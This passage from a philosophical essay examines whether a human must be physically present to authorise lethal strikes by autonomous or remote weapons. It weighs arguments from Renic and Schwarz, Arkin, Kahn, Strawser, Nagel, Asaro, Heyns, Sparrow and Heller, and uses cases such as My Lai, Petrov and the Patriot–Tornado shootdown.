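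Shift work, long hours and the daily return to family life cause some of this strain, so not all of it is moral distress. Distress is also different from restraint, since crew members can carry out a strike and sleep badly afterwards. The Predator crew at Uruzgan watched their targets for hours and grew more suspicious of them. The studies do, however, undermine the idea that a remote operator cannot feel the weight of a killing.

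### Systematic killing

Restraint can also fade without hatred. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, argue that much of the worst violence in modern history was orderly, and that autonomous weapons make killing more orderly still. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three processes that weaken people's inhibitions against violence. Authorisation replaces a subordinate's own judgement with a superior's approval. Routinisation breaks the killing into small technical tasks, leaving fewer moments when anyone would stop to think. Dehumanisation stops perpetrators from seeing their victims as people to whom moral rules apply.

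In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, which gave soldiers a reason to count anyone in loose black clothing as an enemy. The US drone programme first targeted confirmed terrorists of the highest rank, but its standards slipped as strikes became routine. An intelligence source quoted by Renic and Schwarz said that analysts following a man would stop using his name and call him a "selector". Barack Obama later said the machinery had become too easy to use and that he had imposed reforms to remind people it was not target practice.

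Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to intensify all three processes. Operators defer to a classification they cannot check, much as they would to a superior. Designers, commanders and operators each handle part of the task. The software represents a person in the street as a pattern, and the system attacks when that pattern is similar enough to others. Renic and Schwarz do not consider this morally close to genocide, but they think it repeats some of the conditions that have made mass killing easier.

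Their account of how restraint fades is persuasive, but it supports the case for physical presence less than it may seem to. Many of the soldiers who killed for the body count did so at rifle range. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told his roughly 500 men to shoot the Jews of the Polish town of Józefów, and offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to it. According to Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men*, about a dozen accepted at once. Others dropped out during the day, some because they could not bear what they were doing, but most continued even though they had been allowed to refuse, and the battalion shot some 1,500 people at point-blank range.

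The drone programme also suggests that distance alone does not determine whether people dehumanise their targets. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge in a note that the programme's dehumanising effects appeared mainly among policymakers, and that many accounts of the crews describe intimacy with the target and psychological strain. Both groups were far away, but the crews spent their days watching particular people, while the policymakers worked with lists and categories. An officer two hundred kilometres away who has to ask what one man is carrying may be less likely to act out of routine than a soldier on the street who is clearing his thirtieth house.

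### Fear and revenge

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that human emotion in war does more harm than good. In a passage that Renic and Schwarz quote, he writes that robots can be designed "without emotions that cloud their judgment". A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so its designers can have it wait in doubtful cases where a frightened soldier would shoot first. It also wouldn't kill to avenge a dead friend. Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke the rules it had been given.

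He supports his low estimate of soldiers with a US Army mental health survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, conducted between August and October 2006. It was the first such survey to cover battlefield ethics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. JURIST's *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted* (2007) reports that only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants or damaged property unnecessarily. Gulf News' *US troops admit abuse* reports that about a third had insulted or cursed at civilians. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, 41% of soldiers and 44% of marines said torture should be allowed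 to save a comrade's life.

These answers concern attitudes and mistreatment in general and don't show how often anyone killed a civilian. The survey also had no comparison group of remote operators, who might hold the same views. The variation among the troops is more useful for the question of presence. According to *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007), the Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that troops who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed symptoms of mental illness were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants. Anger and trauma could lead to mistreatment, or something else, such as a violent posting, could cause all of them. Still, roughly two-thirds of the troops had lost a team member or knew someone who had been killed or badly hurt, experiences that come from being at the front.

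The survey also counts against the simplest version of reason (b). Soldiers insult, beat and torture people at close range, and that closeness did not stop the tenth who admitted mistreatment.

Arkin's argument has a gap too. If whoever decides should not be terrified or grieving, a person in a safe place meets that condition about as well as a robot does. The remote controller with live video and two minutes to think can wait to see whether the tube is a drainpipe, because she is in no danger if it isn't. To favour the machine over her, Arkin must also claim that software can judge what is happening in the street as well as she can.

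### Thompson at My Lai and Petrov in the bunker

Whatever closeness does to people's willingness to kill, some individuals have refused, and two famous ones did it from very different places.

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers under Lieutenant William Calley entered the Vietnamese village of My Lai expecting enemy troops, found civilians, and killed between 175 and 500 of them. Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, retell how Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the killing from the air and landed several times to try to stop it. He told Calley that the villagers appeared to be civilians and that nobody had fired on the Americans, but Calley told him to mind his own business. Thompson then ordered his crew to shoot any American soldiers who fired on him or the villagers, and went to get a group of villagers out of a bunker himself.

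On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow when Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. His job was to pass warnings up the chain of command, but he reported these as a false alarm because he thought a real first strike would use far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had been about half sure. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warnings.

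Thompson is the best example the presence camp has. He led villagers out of a bunker, which he could not have done by radio. But Calley's riflemen were closer to the villagers than he was and had been looking at them for longer, and although some refused to fire, many did fire. Thompson came from outside the company, did not take orders from Calley, and had seen from the air that there was no enemy in the village. Being outside the unit probably helped him as much as being near the victims.

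Petrov was on a different continent from the people a Soviet counter-attack would have killed, and he relied on technical knowledge and a few minutes of thought. Soviet leaders might have waited even if he had reported an attack, so it is unclear how much his decision changed. But the case shows that someone can doubt a machine, and act on that doubt, while far from any potential victim.

### What a checkpoint needs

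Both men had three things that a moral checkpoint requires. The first is a place in the sequence, meaning that the person decides before the harm occurs and the strike depends on that decision. The second is the capacity to judge, including enough information and a mind clear enough to use it. The third is the power to stop what is happening.

| Person | Place in the sequence | Capacity to judge | Power to stop |
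|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | Arrived while the killing was going on | Saw civilians and no enemy | None by rank; an aircraft and an armed crew |
| Calley's riflemen | Each man's own shot | Saw the same civilians, under pressure from officers and comrades | Each could hold his own fire |
| Petrov | Between the satellites and the high command | Knew how the system could fail | His report, so far as others relied on it |
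| Controller in the doorway whose message arrives late | None: the strike does not wait for her | Sees the man and the tube | None |

Physical presence can improve a person's judgment by giving them a better view, or impair it through fear. The person present is often the last to see the target before the weapon hits. Whether the army holds the strike for that person's approval depends on its procedures and communications.

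Being at the scene gives a soldier the power to refuse only in special cases. A soldier with a rifle has to be there to shoot, so the person who sees the victim can also decide not to fire. This may be why keeping a soldier forward sounds like a way to keep a moral check. Once a drone does the shooting, the soldier can still be in the street but no longer decide whether to fire. Thompson's method of putting himself in the way also works poorly against a missile, unless the person guiding it sees him and can still divert it.

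Probasco and Jang ask whether a machine could do what Thompson did. They imagine a "Thompson drone", which they say is not possible today, that would fly above an assault, recognise unarmed civilians and tell the troops. It would be a tool if it only relayed pictures, a coach if it urged the soldiers to cease fire, and an enforcer if it threatened to shoot them. Soldiers could ignore a coach, though less freely if it also reported them to headquarters. Calley ignored a human shouting in his face, so a coach might well have failed at My Lai. An enforcer might have succeeded, but one that mistook a disguised fighter for a civilian would shoot soldiers on its own side for defending themselves.

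If machines cannot make moral judgements, the enforcer could prevent a massacre but would not be a moral checkpoint. The version that reports to headquarters is more promising here, because it could show a distant officer what Thompson saw from his helicopter, and that officer would have the rank to order Calley to stop.

### The choice not to fire

Thompson and Petrov were each right about the facts, but Shany and Shereshevsky think the power to refuse would matter even if machines never got the facts wrong. They start from the law of armed conflict, which permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never requires it. A soldier can therefore spare a lawful target for any reason, or for none. An autonomous weapon that nobody can interrupt attacks every target that fits its instructions, so it uses that permission to the full. They conclude that such weapons remove something valuable from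 war.

The main example comes from George Orwell, by way of Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. In the Spanish Civil War, Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire, though the law would have allowed it. He admitted that he was a poor shot, but he also did not feel like shooting a man in that state.

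Shany and Shereshevsky base their case on the outcome staying open until someone chooses it, rather than on compassion, since critics can answer that soldiers are also cruel. But openness can't be enough. Suppose an engineer programmed a drone to spare one lawful target in fifty at random. A man in its path would have some chance of living, perhaps a better one than he would have with a strict soldier, but nobody would have shown him mercy. The argument therefore depends on a person choosing. That person can hold fire, as Orwell did, but can also choose badly, as Calley's men did when they killed villagers whom the law protected.

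They allow for this in part, writing that if machines reduced harm dramatically, that could outweigh the value of choice, but they give no figure for "dramatically". Suppose that over a year human operators would spare twenty enemy soldiers whom a machine would have killed, but would mistakenly kill thirty civilians whom the machine would have recognised. Someone who insists on human choice would have to explain to thirty families why preserving it justified those deaths. The explanation would be easier if the numbers were reversed, and nobody yet knows which case is closer to the truth. They also accept that designers might one day build a machine that imitates human restraint, which would weaken the argument from the structure of the law.

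None of this requires the person to be at the scene. Meaningful human control is the disputed standard for how far people must understand, direct and be able to stop a weapon. Shany and Shereshevsky define it as an operator's ability to intervene at some point during the engagement, which a remote controller with a veto has. Orwell was about a hundred yards from the soldier he chose not to shoot, and a good camera would have shown a remote operator that the man was holding up his trousers.

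The weak point of this objection to autonomous weapons is that it requires so little of the person who chooses. It exempts decision-support systems because the user can still formally refuse, even if automation bias means that he seldom does. The exemption rests on two claims. The first is that someone who trusts the software trusts it about whether a target is lawful, and must still decide for himself whether to show mercy. The second is that pressure does not remove choice, since courts hold soldiers responsible for what they do under heavy pressure from comrades and superiors.

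That would make the controller with one narrow picture, a "reject" button and ten seconds to decide a sufficient safeguard, although she has only nominal authority. Her case differs from that of a soldier whose comrades urge him to shoot, because he can still see a reason not to, while she may have no way of finding one. Orwell's decision depended on the man's trousers, which had nothing to do with whether he was a lawful target, and there is no reason for software that sorts targets by lawfulness to pass on such details. If Orwell had received only a grid reference and ten seconds to decide, he would not have known about the trousers, though he would have been just as free to hold his fire.

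## Whether killing requires risk or a human encounter

Suppose the controller in the doorway and the controller at the command post would always make the same decisions, so the same people would die whichever was in charge. Better perception, stronger restraint and the power to refuse would then give no reason to prefer one controller to the other. Someone could still object to the remote killings because the killer was in no danger or because nobody met the victim as a human being.

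### Kahn's argument from mutual danger

Soldiers are allowed to kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing wrong. They may shoot a conscript without warning while he guards a bridge, even if he has never hurt anyone. Paul Kahn, a legal theorist at Yale, argues in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that this is permitted because soldiers pose a danger to each other.

1. Most enemy soldiers are not guilty of anything that would justify killing them.
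2. A soldier may kill them anyway because they threaten him and he threatens them, so that each acts in self-defence.
3. An army that can kill without exposing its own people to danger faces no such threat.
4. Its soldiers therefore lose the general permission to kill, and may use force only as police do.

Every army tries to protect its soldiers, but an army that protected them from all risk would lose the right to send them to kill.

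Simpson (2015), in *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry*, explains how much more the rules of policing would restrict killing than the rules of war do. In war, a pilot may bomb an enemy outpost whose occupants threaten nobody at that moment. Police may use force only against people they reasonably suspect of wrongdoing, and may kill only to stop an imminent threat to someone's life. Even if police know that everyone in a building is planning a killing spree, they may not blow it up. They have to arrest the plotters or wait for them to attack.

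Kahn wrote three years after NATO's air war over Kosovo, in which no allied airman died in combat. A drone operator is even safer, and an army that sent only autonomous weapons into battle would have nobody within the enemy's reach.

### Gunners, bombers and snipers

The second step of Kahn's argument can apply to individuals or to whole armies. If it applies to individuals, the person who kills must be in danger from the person killed. An artillery crew fifteen kilometres behind the line would then have no right to fire at infantry who cannot reach it, and a bomber crew flying above the range of the enemy's missiles would have no right to attack. Heller therefore objects that if killing without personal risk is wrong, nearly all killing in modern combat, including killing by snipers, is as wrong as killing by autonomous weapons.

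A defender of the rule could accept this and condemn them all, but the rule would also bind people resisting an invasion. If their howitzers outranged the enemy's, they would have to hold fire until the enemy came close enough to shoot back. Few people who worry about drones believe that, and those who do are objecting to most of the past century's warfare.

Kahn's argument is more plausible when applied to armies. The gunners are safe, but the infantry they support are not, and the two sides as a whole endanger each other. In *Asymmetric Killing* (2020), Neil Renic, who co-wrote *Crimes of Dispassion*, compares sniping and crewed bombing with campaigns that the United States fought only with drones. He defines the problem as near-complete safety for one side across an entire conflict zone. Most artillery fire is acceptable by that standard, but a war fought only with drones may not be.

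This version still permits the gunner to kill, but it drops the claim that the person who decides must be in danger. In the town where the drone spots the man with the tube, two armies are fighting and the remote controller has comrades in the streets. Her side is at risk, so she has the same permission to kill as the gunner. An autonomous weapon fighting alongside those troops would also meet the condition.

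Even if soldiers had to follow police rules, the person who shoots would not need to be in danger, because people may defend others as well as themselves. A police marksman on a roof may shoot a gunman who is about to kill a hostage, though the gunman cannot hurt the marksman. If the tube is a launcher and the man is aiming it at soldiers in a doorway, the remote controller may stop him for the same reason.

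It would also be perverse to put her in danger to make the killing legitimate. Someone who walks up to an armed man so that he will threaten her, and then shoots him, has a weaker claim to self-defence than someone who kept away.

### Simpson's doubt about policing

Simpson has some sympathy with Kahn but doubts the last step of his argument. He imagines a weak aggressor whose troops gather in a camp near a powerful state's border. If the powerful state may only police, its soldiers must either wait for the attack or enter the camp and try to arrest people who are ready to fight. They would then be in danger, although they were limited to policing because they were safe. Simpson also expects a longer conflict with more deaths on both sides, since people who know they will lose a battle don't always surrender.

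Kahn's defenders can answer the first part of this objection. Police often put themselves in danger to make an arrest, and they may defend themselves if the suspect shoots. A duty to attempt an arrest first is consistent with gaining a right to fight if the attempt fails. Simpson's prediction about casualties is harder to answer.

He concludes that technology could remove the objection. If enhanced soldiers were almost invulnerable, they could attempt arrests without giving up their safety, and Kahn's case for policing would be persuasive again. The same reasoning applies to a ground robot that can demand surrender and wait while someone shoots at it. An army with such robots would have less excuse for killing people it could capture, so Kahn's argument would give it a reason to use force more sparingly, but not a reason to send a person along.

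### Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk

The American philosopher Bradley Strawser thinks that danger to one's own soldiers is simply something to minimize. In *Moral Predators* (2010) he argues that "it is wrong to command someone to take on unnecessary potentially lethal risks" in carrying out an otherwise just action. A commander who can send a robot to defuse a bomb should not send a sergeant. Strawser concludes that a commander has a duty to use a drone if it can carry out a justified strike as well as a crewed aircraft.

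Strawser's principle does not require removing people from the decision. In a later paper with Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, he objects to autonomous weapons on the ground that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. He therefore rejects the demand for risk but still requires human judgement, a position close to the authority view.

The principle applies only to unnecessary risk. Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford, argues that NATO killed more civilians in its Kosovo campaign than it would have if its aircraft had flown lower and, above all, if it had also sent ground troops. The victims included ethnic Albanians, whom the campaign was meant to protect. If McMahan is right, the risk NATO avoided was necessary, because taking it would have spared civilians. Strawser can agree, since he defends a duty to use remote weapons only where they do the job as well as the alternatives.

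This is the best argument for accepting danger, and it sometimes favours presence. If soldiers could tell a launcher from a drainpipe only by going into the street, they might owe it to the townspeople to go. But they would be accepting the danger only because going would help them make a better decision.

The roboticist Aaron Johnson and the philosopher Sidney Axinn argue that honour requires human beings to risk sacrifice, and that an enemy who hates a dishonourable opponent will be slower to make peace. Heller accepts the point about peace, but replies that armies can behave honourably by obeying the laws of war and treating people humanely, neither of which requires a soldier to be ready to die. His reply is sound as far as honour affects the enemy, because a villager whose house was spared has little reason to care whether the pilot was afraid.

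### Nagel on hostility towards a person

The other objection to remote killing concerns the victim. In *War and Massacre* (1972), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that some acts of war are wrong even when they would save lives overall, because hostile treatment of a person must be justified by something about that person. If a taxi driver overcharges you, you may argue about the fare, but you may not let down his tyres or mock his accent. Similarly, a soldier may fire at a man throwing grenades at him, but may not kill the man's children to make him stop.

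Nagel also proposes that an attacker should be able, at least in imagination, to offer the victim a justification. A soldier with a bayonet could tell his enemy that it is "either you or me". Nobody could offer a comparable justification to the people of Hiroshima, who were killed to make their government surrender.

Nagel's principle requires neither closeness nor danger, although the bayonet example may suggest that it requires both. The remote controller could tell the man with the tube that she is firing because he is about to kill the soldiers in the doorway. That reason is about him, and it would be just as good if she were in the street. Soldiers who shoot villagers at close range to frighten the next village violate the principle, even though they can see their victims' faces.

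The implications of Nagel's principle for software are less clear. A weapon that attacks anyone carrying a rocket launcher responds to something about the target, and its designers could explain why that feature matters. If it mistakes a drainpipe for a launcher, a soldier could have made the same error. To rule out the weapon, a critic has to add a requirement that someone think about the victim as a person at or near the time of the killing. Three writers have tried to justify this requirement.

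### Asaro, Heyns and Sparrow

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that states and soldiers have a duty not to let a machine initiate lethal force unless a human has determined that it is legitimate "in each and every case". He bases this duty on the rights to life and to due process. A commander who releases a weapon against a class of targets for an hour has not made that determination for each case. But the duty does not require the person who decides to be in any particular place. Similarly, a judge can give a defendant a fair hearing by video link, but not if the judge wrote the verdict before the trial.

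Heyns reaches a similar position by appealing to dignity. He describes a machine as "bloodless and without morality or mortality", and argues that letting it determine whether to use force against someone may amount to treating that person as an object. He therefore wants a human to decide afresh each time. His word "mortality" does not have to mean that the killer should be at risk, since a drone operator is mortal even if she is safe at work. In his 2013 report to the United Nations, Heyns distinguished between being far from the fighting and being detached from the decision to kill. He wrote that remote weapons had already produced the physical distance and that autonomous weapons would add the detachment. His argument for a fresh decision addresses the detachment.

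The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow is more doubtful about his own argument. In *Robots and Respect* (2016) he maintains that enemies in war must still have a relationship in which they acknowledge each other's humanity. A robot cannot have such a relationship, so none exists if the robot is the killer. But Sparrow concedes that the robot may be only a tool that one person uses to try to kill another. The relationship would then be between the victims and the officer who authorised the weapon's release, and he does not think it fails merely because the officer cannot know who the victims will be.

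On that view, respect needs only a person somewhere in the chain, perhaps far away and hours earlier. Sparrow's remaining objection is that respect depends partly on convention, as it does in the treatment of a corpse. If people widely regard sending a robot to kill someone as treating him like vermin, sending one expresses contempt whatever the officer privately feels. This is a reason not to use the weapon at all, because using it would still be an insult if the officer stood next to it in the street.

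Sparrow is less strict about distance in one respect than the argument for physical presence requires. In a 2012 essay he wrote that if a bombardier can have a relationship with the combatants thousands of feet below, it is unclear why the person who orders an autonomous weapon into action could not have one with its victims. He does not claim there that the bombardier has such a relationship, but anyone who thinks so should accept that a drone operator can have one too, since she usually sees far more of the people she attacks.

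He does have other worries about remote weapons. In *War without Virtue?* (2013) he argues that flying drones gives operators little opportunity for courage and may erode the virtues that armed forces try to cultivate. Simpson, citing a paper the two wrote together, also counts him among those who think that a very one-sided fight narrows the circumstances in which the stronger side may kill. The first worry is about what remote war does to soldiers over a career and the second is about the balance between armies, so neither gives an individual victim a claim to have his killer nearby.

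### Heller's exchange with Schwarz and Renic

In a 2023 article, Heller disputes the dignity arguments by comparing autonomous weapons with older ones. The crew of a B-52 at 25,000 feet knows nothing about the individuals below. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, searches for any submarine within range after a helicopter drops it. Soldiers who practise reconnaissance by fire shoot at a suspected position to make the enemy move or shoot back, without knowing whether anyone is there. Heller argues that if reducing people to data or to a location is an affront to their dignity, armies have been doing this for decades with little protest.

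He also doubts that human killers feel the weight of what they do. For example, Heller quotes a man he describes as a drone pilot, who said that killing people was "like squashing an ant". The speaker was actually Steven Green, an American infantryman who was telling the reporter Andrew Tilghman in 2006 about shooting a man at a checkpoint in Iraq. The quotation still shows that a human killer may feel nothing, but it is evidence against the presence position because Green was close enough to see the man he shot.

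Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that Heller has chosen weak versions of his opponents' arguments. They say that few critics, if any, claim that killing is legitimate only if the killer risks their own life. Their reply carries some weight because Renic has written a book about risk in war. Johnson and Axinn come close to being exceptions, but Schwarz and Renic are right about Asaro, Heyns and Sparrow, whose arguments about respect do not depend on risk.

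Schwarz and Renic say that the older weapons are a poor comparison on the question of dignity, because a torpedo that listens for submarines works within much narrower limits than software that picks out human targets from many kinds of data. They also distinguish knowing a target's characteristics from understanding what a human target is and what it means to kill one. A soldier firing into a treeline may know nothing about who is there, but he understands what he is doing and can take responsibility for it. Their underlying claim is that human life makes sense only within human relations, so a machine cannot take over the decision to end it.

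As the treeline example shows, they do not require the soldier to see his victim, let alone meet him. But they ask whether programming a weapon in advance can be the same as deciding to kill in the moment, and they plainly think it is not. A remote controller who can veto each strike could satisfy them, while a commander who released a weapon an hour ago probably could not.

Responding to Schwarz and Renic in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller asks why killing by machines with no conception of the value of life would make war more violent, and how human agency in every decision would prevent barbarism. He suspects they are relying on the idea that only a human can choose, out of compassion, not to kill. He answers that sparing lawful targets can have bad consequences, and that humans who can feel compassion can also feel fear and anger. He judges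 autonomous weapons by whether they can reduce civilian deaths and unnecessary suffering among combatants, and says he will join the campaign to ban them if they cannot.

Heller's questions are fair to the parts of their article that predict a less humane war, but they don't address the claim about respect, which was not a prediction. Someone can think a defendant is entitled to a human judge without believing that judges convict fewer innocent people than software would. Heller complains that his critics' position is not falsifiable while his is. His forecast about machines is falsifiable, but his premise that suffering is what counts is a moral claim, which casualty figures could not refute either.

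Heller is more convincing about the deaths that insisting on respect could cause. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who oppose autonomous weapons on principle, admit that cutting civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000 might outweigh their objection. Sparrow also allows that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for using the weapons. Since the 9,000 people who would otherwise die also have dignity, the arguments from respect give a reason for a person to consider each target, but the strength of that reason depends partly on how many more people would die as a result.

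### What a face-to-face requirement would involve

Asaro's and Heyns's arguments support having someone consider the particular target, but they give no reason for that person to be physically present. Writers such as the legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen support a stricter requirement. Ulgen holds that without face-to-face killing, some people count as more valuable than others. She cites evidence from Yemen that people suffer more psychological harm from the threat of drones than from soldiers. Heller points out that those drones had human pilots, so the evidence cannot show that people fear autonomy. It bears more directly on distance, but people may dread drones because they hover for days or because nobody can surrender to them, and neither reason shows that a killing by someone nearby is more respectful.

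Being nearby does not guarantee an encounter either. The controller in the doorway is trying to keep out of sight, and if she gives the word, the man with the tube will die without learning that she existed, just as he would if she were two hundred kilometres away. A sniper's victim does not encounter the killer any more than a drone's victim does. A defender of presence who wanted to make an encounter necessary would have to require that the victim know of the killer, which would rule out ambushes and most attacks at night. The victim might not benefit from this requirement. Heller cites the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who suggests that it may be worse to die at the hands of someone who could take pity on you and will not.

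Searching for the wounded and collecting them is one form of respect that requires someone to be there. The First Geneva Convention obliges the parties to a conflict to do this, particularly after an engagement. The duty comes after the decision to fire, and a medic can perform it just as well as the person who made that decision. If a target survives a strike, the remote controller can radio for someone to go to him, but only if her army still has someone nearby.

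## What makes authority over a strike genuine

Asaro and Heyns want a human to judge each target. That person must be able to judge the target and to spare it, and an officer with a "reject" button may be unable to do either. Those who hold the authority position have to explain what such an officer lacks.

### Six conditions

The full rebuttal to the presence argument starts from the reason for wanting a human to decide at all, which is that a killing should depend on a person's judgement that it is justified. To form that judgement, the person needs information, time and competence. For the strike to follow it, the person must be free to refuse and must have a working means to stop the weapon. Because the judgement concerns somebody else's life, the person must also be answerable for it. Distance can weaken any of these conditions, sometimes so badly that the person has to go to the scene,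 but the reason for going is to restore the condition.

An army that meets five of the six conditions may think it has done enough, so each condition needs a case in which only that one is missing. The controller at the command post, who has cameras, a line to the troops and a veto, starts with all six.

If she lost the line to the troops and every camera except one, which points straight down and shows neither end of the tube, she could still refuse because she doesn't know what the man is carrying, provided the drone waits for her decision. Missing information does more damage when the strike goes ahead unless she objects, or when she doesn't realise that anything is missing. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. According to George Tenet, then director of the CIA, the planners were aiming at a Yugoslav arms agency, had located it by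 an unsuitable method, and checked the result against databases that showed the embassy at its old address. Nobody had to decide in seconds, and several people could have cancelled the mission. Autonomous weapons put the operator's knowledge of the strike at risk by design, because she may not know precisely which target the weapon will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

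She has enough time only if she can look, decide and send an order, and the weapon can respond, before impact. If those steps take forty, twenty, five and ten seconds, she needs seventy-five seconds. With seventy left she will be too late, although an inquiry might later find that she had more than a minute. She would need even longer to ask the troops what they can see.

If a supply officer takes her place for the night, he has the same pictures, the same minute or two and the same veto. But he has never seen a rocket launcher from above, and he doesn't know that the software tends to mistake pipes for launchers when the sun is low. He lacks competence with both the scene and the machine. Petrov had competence with the machine, which is partly why he doubted the Soviet satellites.

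A commander can take away a controller's freedom to refuse without changing her equipment, by telling her that anyone who rejects a target the software rates above 90% will lose their post. Military law protects a soldier who refuses a clearly unlawful order, but generally not one who refuses a lawful order because she thinks the killing is unjustified, even though such refusals are part of exercising moral judgement. An officer whose job is to approve strikes has more freedom to refuse, because the law permits attacks on enemy combatants but doesn't require any particular attack. The officer who approves a strike is therefore more likely to have genuine authority over it than the soldier who carries it out.

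Her veto can also fail mechanically. She may press the button in time, but the drone may lose its link and attack anyway. An artillery shell has no link, so whoever fires one has to finish judging the strike before firing. If the facts may change during the flight, being able to stop the weapon only before launch is not enough.

Finally, she could have all of this but work for an agency that keeps no record of who approved what. She may judge as carefully as before, so the strike still has a moral checkpoint, but the man's family, a court or her own superiors would have nobody to ask for reasons. Answerability also matters before the strike, because expecting to explain a decision changes how people make it. In a 1999 review of experiments on this effect, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more self-critically if they know beforehand that they must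 justify their reasoning to someone whose views they do not know.

Different people often meet different conditions. At Kunduz, the gunship crew, the ground commander and headquarters together had nearly everything the decision needed, but they did not combine what they knew before the crew fired.

### The authority to wage war

Philosophers of war use the similar phrase "legitimate authority" for the right to take a community to war, which is different from genuine authority over a strike. Thomas Aquinas held in the thirteenth century that a just war needs the authority of a sovereign, a just cause and a right intention. The first requirement rules out wars by private citizens who raise their own armies. Later writers have given the sovereign's role to states, parliaments or the UN Security Council.

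Legitimate authority to wage war is different from genuine authority over a strike. A parliament that properly declares war has the first but usually no say over a particular strike, and its vote does not give an officer who has only ten seconds more time to look. An officer in an army that started an illegal war may still have genuine authority over a strike, and may use it to spare the man with the drainpipe, though this does not make the war just.

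### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven consider the weapon together with the people and procedures around it. They adapt a theory of responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control what they do when the process that leads them to act is their own and responds to reasons. A driver having a seizure, for example, lacks this control because he would not brake for a child.

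Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for meaningful human control. One of these, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The test is whether the system would behave differently if those facts were different. Soldiers have a reason to attack a man aiming a launcher but not a man carrying a drainpipe, so a system that tracks their reasons would fire only on the man with the launcher.

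Tracing requires the system's conduct to lead back to at least one person who helped design or use it and who understands what it can do and what its effects may be. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver cannot control the car when it crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink before driving.

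| Version of the street case | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Present, with authority | Yes: if she sees a drainpipe, the drone does not fire | Yes, to her, if she understands the software |
| Present, without authority | No: what she sees cannot change the strike | Not to her; perhaps to whoever set the ten-second rule |
| Remote, with authority | Yes: the video and the troops can change her answer | Yes, to her, if she understands the software |
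| Remote, without authority | No: she cannot tell a pipe from a launcher in time | Weakly to her; more plausibly to whoever designed her job |

The results depend on her authority, not her location. The table also shows that tracing can succeed where tracking fails. If the officer who set the ten-second rule knew that radio messages take longer than that, the killing can be traced to him. That gives the townspeople someone to blame, but it does not make the man with the drainpipe any safer.

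In one respect, tracking requires less than genuine authority does. Suppose the software could reliably distinguish drainpipes from launchers on its own, and its designers and the commander understood it well. The drone could then meet both conditions even if nobody had considered this man. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can have meaningful control over a system without operating it directly. Asaro could not accept this case, because he wants a human to determine that force is legitimate each time it is used.

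A second difficulty is whose reasons the system should track. The commander may want the street clear by dusk while the controller wants to be sure about one man. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020), using self-driving cars as their example, arrange reasons on a scale from the operator's immediate intentions to the distant aims of designers and society. A weapon can respond well to reasons at one end of that scale and badly to those at the other, so asking whether it is under "human" control is not enough.

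### Permissions and limits set in advance

The air defence statuses "weapons hold", "tight" and "free" are permissions that a commander gives beforehand. An unidentified aircraft may be fired on under "free" but not under "tight", which requires a positive identification. "Free" can be reasonable in airspace closed to civilian traffic, where friendly aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query.

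Nearly everyone in a street is unidentified, so under "free" the man with the tube is a permitted target whatever he is carrying. Under "tight", the drone may fire at him only if a software label of "probable rocket launcher" counts as positive identification. Under "hold", the decision returns to the controller, because the drone has to wait for an order about him unless it or the troops it protects are under attack.

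The exception for self-defence can be broad. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew fired to defend themselves. The British inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The officers who accepted those criteria had unintentionally judged in advance that something flying like that Tornado was a missile. Small Wars Journal counts this as one of two Patriot incidents that together killed three coalition aircrew.

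A commander can narrow an advance permission by limiting how long the weapon operates, where, and against what. Time limits matter because the scene changes. Suppose a commander finds a road empty of civilians, and civilian vehicles arrive at random, once every four hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/4), which is about 4% in ten minutes, 22% in one hour and 78% in six. If the weapon patrols twice as much road with the same traffic, the one-hour chance rises to 39%.

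What happens to those vehicles depends on how well the weapon identifies them. In Small Wars Journal, Wesley and Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, cite the retired general John Murray, who compared a young tank gunner with experimental algorithms. The gunner might pass as ready for battle if he could tell friend from foe on 80% of vehicle flash cards, while the algorithms reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks. Wesley and Poynton ask what people are protecting when they treat human action as the safety standard.

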